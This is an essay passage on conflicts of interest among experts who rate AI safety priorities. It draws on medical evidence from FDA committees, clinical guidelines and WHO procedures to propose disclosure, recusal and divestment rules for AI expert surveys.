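*Conflicts of Interest in United States Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees* (Gentilini, Raymakers and Rand, *Value in Health*, 2026) is the most recent review and covers 18 studies. The evidence linking committee members' conflicts to their votes was mixed, and some studies found no significant association. The evidence was much clearer for members of the public who spoke at the meetings, who were consistently more likely to support the product if they had financial conflicts, with odds ratios between 3.0 and 6.1. This is partly because speakers volunteer, whereas the FDA chooses its committee members and checks their interests. Lurie and colleagues also counted 47 cases in which a drug's sponsor had paid for a speaker's travel.

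### Doctors who rate their own procedures

The evidence on professional interests is older and in some respects more relevant to AI surveys. Hutchings and Raine (2006), in *A systematic review of factors affecting the judgments produced by formal consensus*, studied structured methods of collecting expert views, such as Delphi. They found 22 studies that compared different kinds of participant within a group and 30 that compared whole groups. Doctors who performed a procedure tended to rate it as more appropriate than other doctors did. People whose work was subject to a set of performance criteria were more critical of those criteria than outsiders were. Hutchings and Raine found little general evidence about how participants' characteristics other than specialty affect their judgements.

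They recommended groups from several specialties because such groups can take more opinions into account. The Institute of Medicine adds that in five studies, mixed groups generally made more conservative recommendations than groups from a single discipline. But more conservative recommendations are not necessarily more accurate. A mixed group might be cautious about a surgical procedure because the members who aren't surgeons understand the risks better, or because they have never seen a patient benefit from it.

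The best-known example from clinical guidelines is breast cancer screening. *Author's specialty and conflicts of interest contribute to conflicting guidelines for screening* (Norris, Burda and colleagues, 2012) compared 12 guidelines on mammograms for women aged 40 to 49 at average risk. Eight recommended routine screening and four didn't. All five guidelines with a radiologist author recommended it, as did three of the seven without one. Primary care doctors made up 38 percent of authors on the panels that recommended routine screening and 90 percent on those that didn't.

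Twelve guidelines are too few for a firm conclusion. The odds ratio for having a radiologist on the panel was 6.05, with an interval from 0.57 to infinity. The interval has no upper limit because no guideline with a radiologist on the panel opposed routine screening, and it includes 1, so the data are also consistent with no effect. *Conflicting guidelines for screening mammography*, an earlier abstract by Burda, Holmer and colleagues, reports that each additional recent publication on breast disease by a guideline's lead author multiplied the odds of recommending routine screening by 2.32. Two extra papers would then multiply the odds by more than five, which is hard to believe as a general rule.

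Nejstgaard and colleagues looked for studies of non-financial interests and could include only this one. Lisa Bero co-wrote both papers and has also argued that such interests shouldn't be called conflicts. There is no contradiction, because a specialist's profession can shape her recommendation even if "conflict" is the wrong word for it.

### Interest, information and prior views

The radiologists' recommendations have at least three possible explanations. Radiologists may favour mammograms because performing them brings income and standing. They may know something the primary care doctors don't, such as how well the latest equipment detects small tumours. Or they may have believed in early detection before they trained, and chosen radiology partly for that reason.

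The same explanations apply to an employee of a frontier developer who rates some risk from AI lower than academics do. She might be protecting her company. She might have seen unpublished test results that justify her answer. Or she might have already thought the risk was low as a student, and would have refused the job if she hadn't. People who are frightened of AI also join these companies, often to work on safety, so self-selection could just as well produce unusually high ratings.

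The remedy depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is interest, leaving out the employee's answer makes the result more accurate. If it is information, leaving her out loses the best-informed answer in the survey. If it is prior views, the organisers could fix the sample by inviting people with a range of opinions, whoever employs them.

Medical studies only partly separate the three. A general sympathy for industry could explain why members with competitor ties voted for the drug in Lurie's study. It fits Pham-Kanter's results less well, because sympathy alone should have been at least as strong in members with ties to several companies as in members tied only to the sponsor. But the statistical uncertainty is too great to rule it out. The striking figure for advisory boards has the same weakness as the other results, since companies choose their advisers and have good reason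 to choose people who already like the drug.

Kyle and Camara, in *Experts and Financial Ties*, tried to separate skill from bias. They collected data on FDA committee members' degrees, publications and research grants, and built a statistical model that estimated each member's skill and the bias associated with industry ties. Members with ties published more, won more grants from the US National Institutes of Health, and were more skilled according to the model. They were also more likely to vote for a drug. Removing the ties had only a small effect on the probability of a favourable vote. Even this method would have trouble distinguishing the influence of payment from views a member already held. A doctor who has always been enthusiastic about new drugs, and who consults for their makers as a result, would probably look biased in the model even though the payments had not changed her opinion.

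Another way to test whether conflicted experts are better informed is to compare their answers with what later turns out to be true. Policy and Medicine's *Report Finds “Conflicts of Interest” Have No Effect on FDA Advisory Committee* (2015) describes an earlier study by Cooper and Golec, which found that when committees with conflicted members recommended a drug, their decisions were more likely to agree with objective criteria. This supports the information explanation if the criteria are free of industry influence.

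To separate the three causes among AI experts, a study would need data on more than respondents' current employers. The best design would question the same people before and after they joined or left a developer. If their ratings already differed from other experts' before they joined, prior views would be the likely cause. A change after joining could come from either interest or new information. Information should affect whichever items it concerns, while interest should mainly affect items on which the company has something to gain. Departures would also help distinguish the two, because someone who leaves and sells her shares loses much of the interest but remembers what she learned. The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel could produce such data, but only if enough panellists change jobs.

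A Delphi study, in which experts see each other's answers and reasons before rating again, is a cheaper way to test whether conflicts of interest affect ratings. If company employees rate differently from other experts because of information they are free to share, the gap should narrow from round to round. A gap that persists could come from a conflict of interest, but it could also come from confidential test results that justify the employees' ratings and that they can't share.

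### Which way an AI developer's interest points

The medical researchers could test for bias by counting favourable votes, because a drug's maker wants its drug approved. Even then, some results ran opposite to the expected bias. The direction to expect is less clear in an AI priority survey, where the respondent often has no product to approve and an employee of a frontier developer might gain from either a high or a low rating.

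| What she rates | How a high rating could help her | How a low rating could help her |
|---|---|---|
| The risk of an AI catastrophe | Her safety team gets more money, or new rules burden smaller rivals | Her company avoids costly rules and bad publicity |
| The value of detecting hidden capabilities | Her own research attracts funding | Nobody finds a problem that delays a release |
| The danger of publishing a model's weights, the numbers that let others run it | Her company sells access and keeps its weights secret | Her company publishes its weights |
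| The need for outside tests before release | Her company already passes such tests and its rivals don't | Her company would have to pay for the tests and wait for the results |

Her interest may also differ from her employer's. In the first row, the extra money for her team could matter more to her than what the company loses through stricter rules. So two colleagues at the same developer, one in safety and one in sales, could have opposite incentives on the same item.

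This makes the usual comparison unreliable. Suppose ten company employees would all honestly rate a risk at 3 on a five-point scale, but their interests lead five to answer 4 and five to answer 2. Their average is still 3. If academics also average 3, organisers who compare the two groups will find no difference, even though interest changed every employee's answer. A difference between the averages also wouldn't show that interest had caused it. Organisers can do better by writing down, before they see any ratings, which answer to each item would benefit people with each kind of tie, and then checking whether the ratings follow those predictions. Pham-Kanter did much the same with drugs by testing whether members voted in favour of their own interests.

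The finding that people were more critical of performance criteria that applied to themselves suggests that company employees might give low ratings to requirements on developers. On such questions, ties to several companies may not offset one another as they might in a drug vote. Two drug companies with competing products have opposite interests in whether the FDA approves one of them, but two AI developers may both want to avoid an expensive test. Grants from several developers would then all give a professor reason to oppose the test.

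We also can't assume that the effect would be as small as it was on FDA committees. Members of those committees had clinical trials to judge from, and anyone who voted for a drug that plainly didn't work would have had to do so in public. An anonymous survey on AI priorities usually has neither safeguard. There is some indirect support for the idea that evidence restrains bias. *Cancer screening recommendations*, an international comparison of guidelines, notes that the American Urological Association's advice became more conservative when it moved from consensus to an evidence-based process. In the figures from Nejstgaard and colleagues, opinion pieces had by far the highest relative risk. But that estimate is very imprecise, and narrative reviews, which also give writers a lot of freedom, had a lower relative risk than guidelines.

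Like the FDA's public speakers, survey respondents decide for themselves whether to take part. If the people with the most to gain were the most willing to answer, a survey with a response rate as low as the 2025 one's could be biased even if every respondent answered honestly. Comparing respondents with one another wouldn't reveal this bias, because the comparison would leave out the people who didn't respond.

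## Disclosure

Organisers can't look for any of these effects until they know which experts have which ties, and they usually find out by asking. Asking takes little effort and keeps every expert on the panel, which may be why all 54 policies that Xun and colleagues compared require disclosure. The policies differ greatly in what happens next.

### From the form to the published guideline

The Institute of Medicine has two standards for disclosure. Under standard 2.1, candidates for a panel declare their interests in writing to the convenors before the convenors choose the members. They list all current and planned activities relevant to the guideline's scope, whether commercial, noncommercial, intellectual, institutional or connected with patients and the public. Under standard 2.2, members of the prospective panel report and discuss all their conflicts before they start work, and each member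 explains how her conflict could influence the process or a particular recommendation.

Panel members must explain their conflicts of interest as well as name them, and the explanation is the more demanding part. A doctor who consults for a catheter company, for example, has to tell her colleagues that she might favour its antiseptic dressing. The requirement to disclose "current and planned" interests is weaker than it looks, because a member who reads it literally could leave out a job that ended last month.

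WHO's procedure has more steps. Norris says each expert submits a standard form and a curriculum vitae before WHO confirms the invitation. The form covers the interests of the expert, their spouse or partner, and their children. Experts don't have to report a personal investment worth less than US$5,000, or non-monetary research support, such as donated equipment, worth less than $1,000. Norris calls these thresholds arbitrary. She knows of no evidence for any particular figure, and knows of some evidence that much smaller rewards can influence people. The $5,000 threshold also applies to each interest separately, so an expert could own $40,000 of shares in ten holdings of $4,000 each without having to report any of them.

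The WHO staff member in charge of the guideline, called the responsible technical officer, then reads the form alongside the expert's CV and asks about anything unclear. The officer and the head of the department decide whether each declared interest is a conflict, how serious it is and what to do about it. At the start of every meeting, the panel members see one another's declarations and can update their own.

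Each WHO guideline includes a summary of the interests and how WHO dealt with them, and WHO's review committee won't approve a guideline without this summary. The forms stay confidential. A senior officer keeps them for at least ten years, and only the Director-General can authorise their release.

Norris gives model entries for the summary. In one, a doctor reports that she has worked on trials for several drug companies, none involving products related to the guideline. She also owns more than $5,000 of shares in a company that makes an antiviral drug, so WHO excluded her from all discussion of antivirals and from writing the recommendations on them (though elsewhere in the chapter Norris lists such a holding as a reason to keep someone off the panel altogether). From these few lines, readers learn what the tie was, roughly how large it was and what WHO did about it.

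The last of these matters most. Norris insists that disclosing a conflict is not enough to manage it. If the entry had stopped after the shares, a reader would know that one member had a reason to favour antivirals, but not how much that member had said in the discussion or whether anyone had listened, so she couldn't correct the recommendation for the conflict.

### How often disclosure fails

Researchers can rarely tell what experts left out of their declarations. Denmark is an exception because doctors there need permission from the health authority before they can take payment from a drug company, and the authority publishes a list of the doctors who have it. Bindslev, Schroll and colleagues used the list to look up the 254 doctors who had written 45 Danish guidelines on drug treatment (*Underreporting of conflicts of interest in clinical practice guidelines*, 2013).

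They found that 135 of the doctors, or 53 percent, had ties to a drug company in the three years before publication. Forty-three of the 45 guidelines had at least one author with ties, and in eight guidelines every author had them. Only one guideline contained a conflict-of-interest statement. It disclosed conflicts for three of its four authors, so readers could learn about only three of the 135 doctors with ties.

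The 53 percent includes ties to companies whose drugs the guideline may not have covered, though Bindslev and colleagues think this makes little difference because specialists usually work with companies in their own field. It also leaves out some ties, because the authority deletes an entry when the collaboration ends. The team looked further into 30 authors who seemed to have no ties and found old ones for three.

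Many of the Danish doctors may never have seen a disclosure form, so their failure to disclose conflicts doesn't show that they lied. Only six of the 14 medical societies had a manual for writing guidelines, and none of the six manuals had a policy on conflicts of interest. Bindslev and colleagues suspect that this explains the low rate of disclosure, and they note that disclosure is more common in American guidelines.

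WHO has a disclosure form and a committee that can refuse a guideline. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Declarations and conflicts of interest in WHO guidelines*, examined 176 guidelines that the committee had approved up to November 2016. Of these, 157 (89 percent) reported on the declarations of outside contributors. Of the 157, 62 percent explained how WHO had collected the declarations and 57 percent how it had assessed them. Fifty-seven guidelines reported at least one conflict, and 45 of these described what WHO had done about it. Usually, WHO had excluded the person from deliberating on or writing the recommendations.

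This is a much better record than Denmark's, but the two studies measured different things. Wang and colleagues counted what the guidelines reported and had no register to check it against. Seventy-five guidelines stated that no contributor had a conflict, and nobody knows how many of those statements a search like the Danish one would have contradicted. Norris, who worked at WHO and prepared its handbook, was also one of Wang's co-authors.

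### Can disclosure make advice worse?

A more awkward objection is that disclosure might change the advice itself. *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore, 2005) reports the best-known evidence, from an experiment with jars of coins.

Some participants, the estimators, had to guess how much money was in each jar, and earned more the closer they came. They saw the jars only briefly and from a distance. Other participants, the advisers, could examine the jars closely and sent the estimators a suggested value. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore varied how the advisers earned their money and what the estimators knew about it:

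- In the first group, advisers earned more when the estimator's guess was accurate, so they had no conflict. They suggested about $16 on average, and the estimators guessed about $14.
- In the second group, advisers earned more when the guess was high, and the estimators didn't know this. The advisers suggested about $20, and the estimators guessed about $17.
- In the third group, advisers again earned more when the guess was high, but the estimators knew. The advisers suggested about $24, and the estimators guessed about $18.

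Disclosure made the advisers exaggerate by a further $4. The estimators became more sceptical, since the gap between the advice and their guesses grew from about $3 to about $6. But this wasn't enough to cancel the extra exaggeration, and estimators who knew about the conflict earned less than those who didn't.

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore suggested two reasons for the advisers' behaviour. An adviser who expects the listener to discount her advice may inflate it to compensate, which they called strategic exaggeration. Or she may feel that a listener who has been warned has no right to complain, which is moral licensing. The same team found support for both in further experiments, published as *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (2011). In one, people discounted biased advice more effectively when they saw it next to unbiased advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sunita Sah, Loewenstein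 and Cain reported that people sometimes felt more pressure to follow advice after the adviser had disclosed a conflict, even though they trusted it less, because refusing would have looked like an accusation.

The main reply came partly from the same researchers. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to take on a conflict. Those who knew they would have to disclose it were more likely to turn it down, so that they could report having none. In a 2019 paper on disclosure as a reminder of professional norms, Sah found that disclosing a conflict can make advice less biased where people strongly expect the adviser to put the client first, as they do in medicine.

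Respondents to a survey of AI experts have a reason to exaggerate strategically only if they expect their individual ratings to be discounted. If only the organisers see a respondent's declaration and readers see only averages, nobody will discount her rating in particular, so she has nothing to compensate for. Moral licensing could still happen, because she may feel that declaring her interests honestly entitles her to rate her own field generously. The deterrent effect that Sah and Loewenstein found will probably be weak. A professor might refuse a consulting fee that she would have to declare in every paper and on every panel, but she is unlikely to refuse it because of one survey, and an employee can't leave her job for that reason.

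The coin experiments are also mainly an argument against using disclosure to warn listeners and then leaving them to work out how to allow for the conflict. Under WHO's procedure, the declaration goes first to someone who can keep the expert out of the discussion. Norris acknowledged that in 2014 little was known about how declarations affect the people who make them, or how other panel members and readers weigh what they learn.

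### Disclosure in AI research

Disclosure is less settled in AI research than in medicine. Bosten and Kleinberg examined 58,687 papers on language technology from 2000 to 2024 and found that 27.65 percent had at least one author with an industry affiliation, rising to more than one in three in 2024. Yet the code of ethics of the Association for Computational Linguistics, which runs the field's main conferences, does not require a conflict-of-interest statement. Bosten and Kleinberg find this odd, since the same researchers must declare their interests when they publish in academic journals. They propose a short statement or a checkbox at submission.

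The affiliations they counted were already public, printed under each paper's title. A statement would add shares, consulting fees and grants.

An article can omit even its authors' affiliations. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* argued that highly committal policy should rest on a high standard of evidence. Five of its 17 authors had company ties that it didn't mention, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). One was Meta's vice president of AI research, and others had co-founded AI and data companies that new rules might affect. A note added in October 2024 said that several authors had unlisted affiliations and were giving only their personal views, but it didn't identify the authors or the companies.

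Casper and colleagues are not neutral, because they were arguing against the article's position. The jobs were not secret either, and most specialists would have recognised at least some of the names. But the article was written to influence policy, and a legislator's assistant probably wouldn't have recognised them. The added note is true, but it is almost useless as disclosure.

The omissions may reflect custom more than concealment. In *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research*, Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) found several papers whose authors acknowledged industry funding and then declared no competing interests. They guess that researchers see such ties as irrelevant to their work. They also counted more than a thousand people who had received grants or fellowships from Meta, but only 472 publications by independent academics that acknowledged Meta's money. The comparison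 is rough, since one recipient might publish ten papers and another none. Among other remedies, they want journals to prompt authors several times, to explain exactly what counts as a competing interest, and to treat a failure to disclose like any other breach of publishing ethics.

A newer checklist, GUIDE-LLM, does explain what counts as a competing interest. Feuerriegel, Barrie and colleagues (2026) published it in *A reporting checklist for large language models in behavioural science*, for studies that use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Marks and Vollberg (2026) reproduce the item on competing interests, with their answer, in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*. For any company with a financial interest in these models, researchers must disclose current or past funding, free computing or model access, present and former jobs, shares, and relatives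 who work there. They must disclose a tie even if they believe it did not affect the research, which rules out the excuse that Bak-Coleman and colleagues suspect is common. The item sets no minimum value, and Marks and Vollberg reported that a public research grant had paid for about $70 of model access and that no AI company had supported them.

GUIDE-LLM applies to the people who write a study. For experts who answer questions, the closest equivalent is ACCORD, a checklist for reporting Delphi studies and other consensus methods in biomedicine. Logullo, van Zuuren and colleagues (2024), in *ACcurate COnsensus Reporting Document (ACCORD) explanation and elaboration*, ask organisers to report the conflicts of everyone involved, including panellists and organisers, and to describe how they managed those conflicts. They see possible uses outside medicine, such as in social science. ACCORD only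 covers reporting, so organisers who did nothing about the conflicts could satisfy the item by saying so.

### Keeping respondents anonymous

WHO names its panel members, so a published declaration doesn't reveal who took part. Survey organisers usually promise that nobody will connect respondents with their answers, and publishing a detailed declaration can break that promise. If a public data file showed that a respondent left a frontier developer in 2024, still owns its shares and now studies hidden capabilities at a Canadian university, her colleagues could probably identify her quickly and read how she had rated every risk.

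Disclosure can bias a survey, because the people with the most to fear from being identified are often those whose answers are most informative. An employee who thinks governments should require outside tests that her company opposes may soften her rating or ignore the survey if she thinks her employer could trace her answers.

Anonymity can mean several things, however. Delphi panellists don't know who gave which rating, but the organisers can still know everyone's name. Some organisers choose to know less. Under the protocol for ACCORD's own Delphi study, *ACCORD guideline for reporting consensus-based methods in biomedical research and clinical practice*, the survey platform would remove identities from individual responses at source. Organisers can therefore choose among three arrangements.

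Publishing participants' declarations by name gives readers the most information and lets anyone who knows of an undeclared interest report it. The organisers can still keep individual ratings secret by listing participants and their interests separately from the results. This suits a document such as the Singapore Consensus, whose contributors are already named. It is riskier for a survey, because if only one employee of a developer took part and the results are broken down by company, readers can use the list to work out which ratings are hers.

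If only the organisers see the declarations, respondents can be frank, and the organisers can compare each declaration with a public curriculum vitae, as WHO staff do. The organisers can reduce the damage from a leak by storing names and ratings in separate files linked by a random code. However, readers have to trust the organisers' judgement, which is hard if the organisers have conflicts too.

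A panel can publish how many of its experts have each type of outside interest without identifying anybody. Logullo and colleagues reprint an example from a skin disease guideline, which reported that 38 percent of its experts had personal financial interests and that none of them could vote on certain treatments. Readers of the Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues would have learned much more from a percentage like this than from the study's vague declaration.

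Totals can still reveal information about individuals when the numbers are small. The three people who rated the importance of the 2025 survey's top-ranked area all gave the same rating, so reporting that one of them owned shares in a developer would have revealed the shareholder's rating. Leaving small numbers out doesn't always help, because readers can subtract. If a table puts each of 53 respondents in one category and shows 30 with no ties, 21 with grants and a blank for shareholders, the blank must be two. Organisers should merge small categories and give totals for the whole survey rather than for each item.

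The best arrangement for most AI safety surveys combines the last two. Organisers would collect full declarations in confidence, then publish totals and explain how they handled the conflicts. The organisers' own declarations should be public and by name, since nobody has promised them anonymity.

### Six questions for an AI safety survey

The following questions would cover most of the ties that respondents couldn't report through the 2025 survey's single industry box. A typical respondent would need about five minutes to answer them.

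1. In the past three years, have you worked for a company that develops general-purpose AI models, as an employee, contractor or adviser? Which one, when, and does any agreement limit what you can say about it?
2. Do you, your partner or your children own shares or options in such a company, other than through a diversified fund? Are they worth less than a month of your income, up to a year of it, or more?
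3. In the past three years, have you or your research group received money, computing or special access to models from such a company? Have you received funding from a foundation or government that supports work on any of the items in this survey?
4. For which items do you do the research, sell a service or hold a well-known public position?
5. Have you applied for a job or funding that the results could affect, or do you expect to in the next year?
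6. On which items could any of these ties influence your answer, and in which direction?

The three-year period matches the Danish study's and includes people who recently left a company. Question 2 has no minimum value. It measures shares against income because $5,000 means something different to a doctoral student than to an early employee of a successful developer, and because respondents may prefer this to stating a sum. Question 6 adapts standard 2.2 to people who never meet. Some respondents will misjudge the direction of the influence or see none, so organisers should use these answers to supplement their own predictions.

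Organisers also need to offer a "prefer not to say" option and should publish how many people chose it. If people with ties are the most likely to choose it, counting them as having none would understate how many respondents have ties.

The disclosure questions could come before or after the ratings, and it isn't obvious which is better. Medical panels collect declarations first because they use them to choose members and assign roles, and a survey that uses declarations to withhold items from some respondents must do the same. For other surveys, the experimental evidence is mixed, since declaring a conflict first could make respondents feel freer to give a biased rating or remind them to be careful. A large survey could ask the questions first for a random half of its respondents and last for the rest, then compare the ratings.

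## Recusal, exclusion and the minority limit

Once organisers know about a tie, they have to decide how much the expert may still do. WHO's *Handbook for Guideline Development* (2014) gives staff four options for a panel member with a conflict:

- She takes part in everything, and the panel and the guideline's readers learn about the conflict.
- She joins every discussion but has no part in formulating the recommendations that her conflict affects.
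- She stays out of those discussions too, and may have to leave the room until the panel has settled the recommendations.
- She doesn't join the panel.

The two middle options are forms of recusal, which means stepping aside from a question while remaining on the panel. A specialist who may speak but not vote can still persuade colleagues who do vote. If she leaves the room, she can't persuade anyone, but the panel loses her knowledge on the question she may know best. The Guidelines International Network accepts the first risk. Its principles let conflicted experts contribute to discussions, but nobody with a direct financial conflict may help decide the direction or strength of a recommendation.

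The Institute of Medicine preferred that experts with conflicts of interest generally not be panel members, though they could advise the panel or review its drafts. WHO even sees some value in comments from people with an obvious stake. Norris gives the example of a soft-drink industry representative reviewing a draft guideline on sugar. The panel knows who sent the comments and can judge them accordingly.

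Organisers can't let the experts decide for themselves whether to step aside. According to the Institute of Medicine, members of the FDA's drug committees regularly disclosed large financial interests but rarely stepped aside.

All four measures have some equivalent in a survey or a Delphi study.

| Measure | Guideline panel | AI safety survey or Delphi study |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure only | The member discusses and votes | The expert rates every item, and the organisers record her tie |
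| Discussion without a vote | The member speaks but doesn't decide | The expert comments on an item but doesn't rate it |
| Leaving the room | The member misses the discussion and the decision | The expert's form omits the item and other people's comments on it |
| Exclusion | The member doesn't join | The organisers don't invite the expert |

Of the panel rules, letting a conflicted expert discuss but not vote transfers least well to surveys. In a one-round survey, the other respondents never see her comments, so only the organisers benefit from them. In a Delphi study, the others see her comments without her name, so they can't allow for her job as a guideline panel could. Organisers could label such comments "from an employee of a frontier developer", provided enough employees take part that the label doesn't identify anyone.

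### Ties that keep an expert out

WHO lists three ties that clearly rule a person out: owning more than US$5,000 of shares in a company that makes or sells a product the guideline considers, holding a patent on a product the panel may recommend, and having a spouse, partner or child who works for the manufacturer.

For some other ties, WHO staff should consider limiting the expert's role:

- She works for a company with an interest in a related product, did so recently, or has been its consultant, adviser or paid speaker.
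- She has financial ties to several companies with a commercial interest in the outcome.
- Such companies have funded her research, whether they paid her or her institution.
- She wrote one of the key studies behind a recommendation, especially if there are few others.
- She has been part of a major research programme on the treatment in question.

Read literally, these lists mean that a doctor whose wife works for the manufacturer can't join the panel, but a doctor who works there himself might only have to leave the room. WHO is unlikely to intend this. Under a more general passage in the handbook, staff should keep out anyone with a significant personal financial interest in such a company, which would cover most employees. The exclusions are also not absolute. In one of the handbook's model entries, a panel member whose spouse works for Merck only leaves the room while the panel discusses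 Merck's drug.

Norris acknowledges that little evidence supports the details. She knows of no evidence that researchers with money from several companies are less biased than those with money from one, or for treating a payment to an institution more leniently than a payment to a person. She suspects that several payments may indicate a generally pro-industry attitude. The handbook doesn't define "recently". Other organisations set different limits. The Institute of Medicine reports that under its 2008 policy, the US Preventive Services Task Force, which advises on screening and other preventive care, barred anyone who earned more than $10,000 a year from medical expert testimony or similar work. The task force's chair and vice chair decided what to do about smaller interests.

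If organisers of an AI safety survey copied WHO's lists, they would exclude a former employee who still has valuable shares in a frontier developer, and an academic with no ties of her own whose husband works at Google DeepMind. A professor with a developer's grant and the founder of a small research field would be candidates for recusal. A critic who has never done research on the subject would face no restriction under these lists, whatever she had said in public, though elsewhere WHO counts a firm public position as an interest to declare.

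### Which items affect a developer

WHO can apply its conflict-of-interest rules because a drug guideline covers specific products. An antiviral manufacturer has an obvious interest in the questions on antivirals and little in those on hand washing. A frontier AI developer, however, has some interest in almost every item on a list of AI risks or safety research. If any interest required recusal, its employees could answer almost none of the survey questions.

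US ethics rules for federal advisory committees suggest a narrower test. A part-time adviser may generally take part in a matter that affects her employer if it applies to a whole class, such as an industry, and has no special or distinct effect on her or her employer. The exemption covers her job but not her shares in the employer. Under this test, an AI company's employee could rate "the risk that AI helps someone build a biological weapon", because the answer has no distinct consequences for her company. She couldn't rate "whether developers should publish their models' weights" if hers were the only large American company that published them.

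The test is harder to apply when the class is very small. A rule on outside testing of the most capable models might affect only five or six companies, making it nearly as specific in practice as a rule that names them. Organisers could therefore consider how the rating would be used. Employees of frontier developers shouldn't rate an item if a high rating would support a requirement that costs those developers money, delays their releases or burdens their competitors. If a high rating would only support public spending on research, the company's gain is usually small and widely shared, so disclosure should be enough unless the employee's own team would get the money.

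Detecting hidden capabilities is a borderline item on the 2025 survey's list. The survey asked about research, and a high rating for a research area doesn't force anyone to delay a release. But better detection methods could easily become the basis of a test that governments require. I expect organisers to disagree about such items, which is a good reason to sort the list before anyone sees a rating.

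Recusal also removes less of a respondent's influence when the result is a ranking. A guideline panel makes each recommendation separately, so a member who steps aside from one has no vote on it. A survey respondent who skips an item can still lower its rank by rating competing items highly. Suppose four respondents without conflicts give outside testing an average of 3.5 and some other research area an average of 3.25. An employee of a developer doesn't rate testing but gives the other area a 5. The other area's average rises to 3.6, which puts it above testing, even though she followed the rule and may have answered honestly. Organisers who want to prevent this have to withhold the whole group of competing items from her, or report the scores without ranking them.

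### Selling the shares

The Institute of Medicine lets some investors join a panel if they give up the investment first. Under standard 2.3, members should divest any investments that they or their families hold in organisations whose interests the recommendations could affect. They also shouldn't do marketing for these organisations or sit on their advisory boards. Under the committee's procedure, candidates agree in advance to these terms, which cover stock options as well as shares. Pham-Kanter's finding about members who advised only a drug's sponsor gives some support to the ban on advisory boards.

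Divestment is simple for an outside expert who owns shares in Alphabet or Microsoft, because she can sell them the same day. The rule needs an exception for diversified funds, because an ordinary index fund contains both companies and the rule would otherwise affect nearly everyone with a private pension.

Shares in a private developer are harder to give up, although companies sometimes allow a sale. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors with the company's authorisation. An expert who cannot sell when she joins a long-running panel may therefore be able to sell later, and the organisers should ask whether she has turned down a chance to sell.

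Unvested shares are shares an employee has been promised but will receive only if she stays in the job, typically in instalments over several years. She can't sell them, so she can get rid of them only by resigning or giving up part of her pay. A government could reasonably ask for this before appointing someone to a two-year post with influence over regulation, but nobody will do it for a survey that takes an hour.

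If an expert holds shares she can't sell, organisers should treat them as a continuing conflict and recuse her. A promise to sell at the next opportunity doesn't solve the problem, because until then she still benefits from a higher price, and she may care more than before about the price in the next few months. A binding promise to give the proceeds to charity is better because it removes her personal gain, although she may still want her chosen charity to get as much as possible.

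A developer's employee who immediately sold all her shares would still depend on the company for her income and promotion. Divestment is therefore most useful for former employees, academics with investments and the organisers.

### Keeping conflicted members in the minority

Under standard 2.4, the Institute of Medicine wants panel members to have no conflicts "whenever possible". It accepts that some panels can't work without members who have conflicts, for example when the relevant surgeons earn much of their income from the operation under review. In that case, those members should be no more than a minority, and the chair should have no conflicts. WHO also asks for a majority without conflicts, and specifies that this covers both financial and non-financial ones.

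The main American cardiology societies once had a slightly looser limit. Their 2008 policy, as the Institute of Medicine describes it, allowed up to 50 percent of a committee to have ties to industry. The societies wanted to balance conflicts of interest rather than remove them, and they barred members with ties from voting on relevant recommendations. They have since required more than half of a committee to be free of relevant ties.

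On a committee of 12, a minority is at most five members and half is six, so these limits differ by one person. If everyone votes and seven votes win, five allied members need two more votes and six need one. Where conflicted members can't vote, as in the cardiology societies, the limit instead keeps them from dominating the discussion and makes sure that enough people remain to decide.

Many organisations have broken their own limit on committee members with conflicts. Campsall, Colizza and colleagues (2016), in *Financial Relationships between Organizations That Produce Clinical Practice Guidelines*, examined 290 guidelines posted on a US government website in 2012 and asked the organisations that produced them about their policies. Of the 60 organisations that described their policies, 41 required a majority of committee members to be free of conflicts. But 25 of those 41 had published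 at least one guideline in which most committee members disclosed financial ties to biomedical companies.

Some of these cases may not be violations. The organisations described their policies in late 2013 and early 2014, so a few may have adopted the limit after publishing the guideline. Campsall and colleagues also counted ties to any biomedical company, whereas an organisation might count only ties relevant to the topic. However, nobody could have found a violation in the 143 of 290 guidelines that had no statement about members' finances. Even if half of the 25 were not violations, that would be a poor record for a rule that an organiser can check by counting. Part of the explanation may be that only 15 of the 60 organisations had a procedure for dealing with breaches of their policy.

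There is little evidence on whether conflict rules change recommendations, but some comes from the same study. Campsall and colleagues scored each organisation on how many of 18 procedures it had, including the minority limit, recusal and a chair without conflicts. Each additional procedure was associated with 9 percent fewer recommendations in favour of patented products and 32 percent more against them. Recommendations on medical products in general, patented or not, showed no such pattern. This is roughly what one would expect if the rules reduced commercial influence, since companies have the most to gain from products under patent.

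I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because the whole analysis included only about 30 negative recommendations. The organisations had between five and 17 procedures, and an increase of 32 percent per procedure would mean that those with 17 made about 28 times as many negative recommendations as those with five, which is hard to believe. Organisations that adopt many rules may also be more cautious about new drugs to begin with, and the study can't separate the effect of recusal or the minority limit from that of the other procedures.

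A survey that adopts the minority limit should apply it to each item, because most raters of a particular item can have conflicts even when most respondents to the survey do not. Suppose a quarter of respondents work for frontier developers and five randomly chosen respondents rate each research area. Developers' employees would be the majority of raters in about one area in ten, or about 11 areas on a list as long as the 2025 survey's. The real number could be higher, since specialists choose what they rate and some specialities exist mainly inside companies.

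Whether a survey can meet the limit also depends on how organisers define a conflict. If they used WHO's definition and counted intellectual interests, the 2025 survey could not have met the limit, because it surveyed published specialists. A limit on financial ties to developers is more practical. Even then, the limit protects a survey less than a panel, because a minority can move an average without winning a vote.

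It also does not stop organisers from choosing people for their opinions. WHO warns of "committee stacking", in which someone with a particular viewpoint picks members who will support a particular recommendation. These members could all be free of financial conflicts. WHO's remedy is to include people known to disagree.

### The European Union's panel

Two official bodies on AI have recently had to choose between these measures, and the European Union went further towards exclusion. In June 2026, it appointed 60 experts to a scientific panel that helps enforce the EU's main law on AI (European Commission, *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support*, 2026). The panel can warn the Commission's AI Office that a particular model poses a serious risk, and it advises on which models should face stricter rules, so its advice can cost a named company money.

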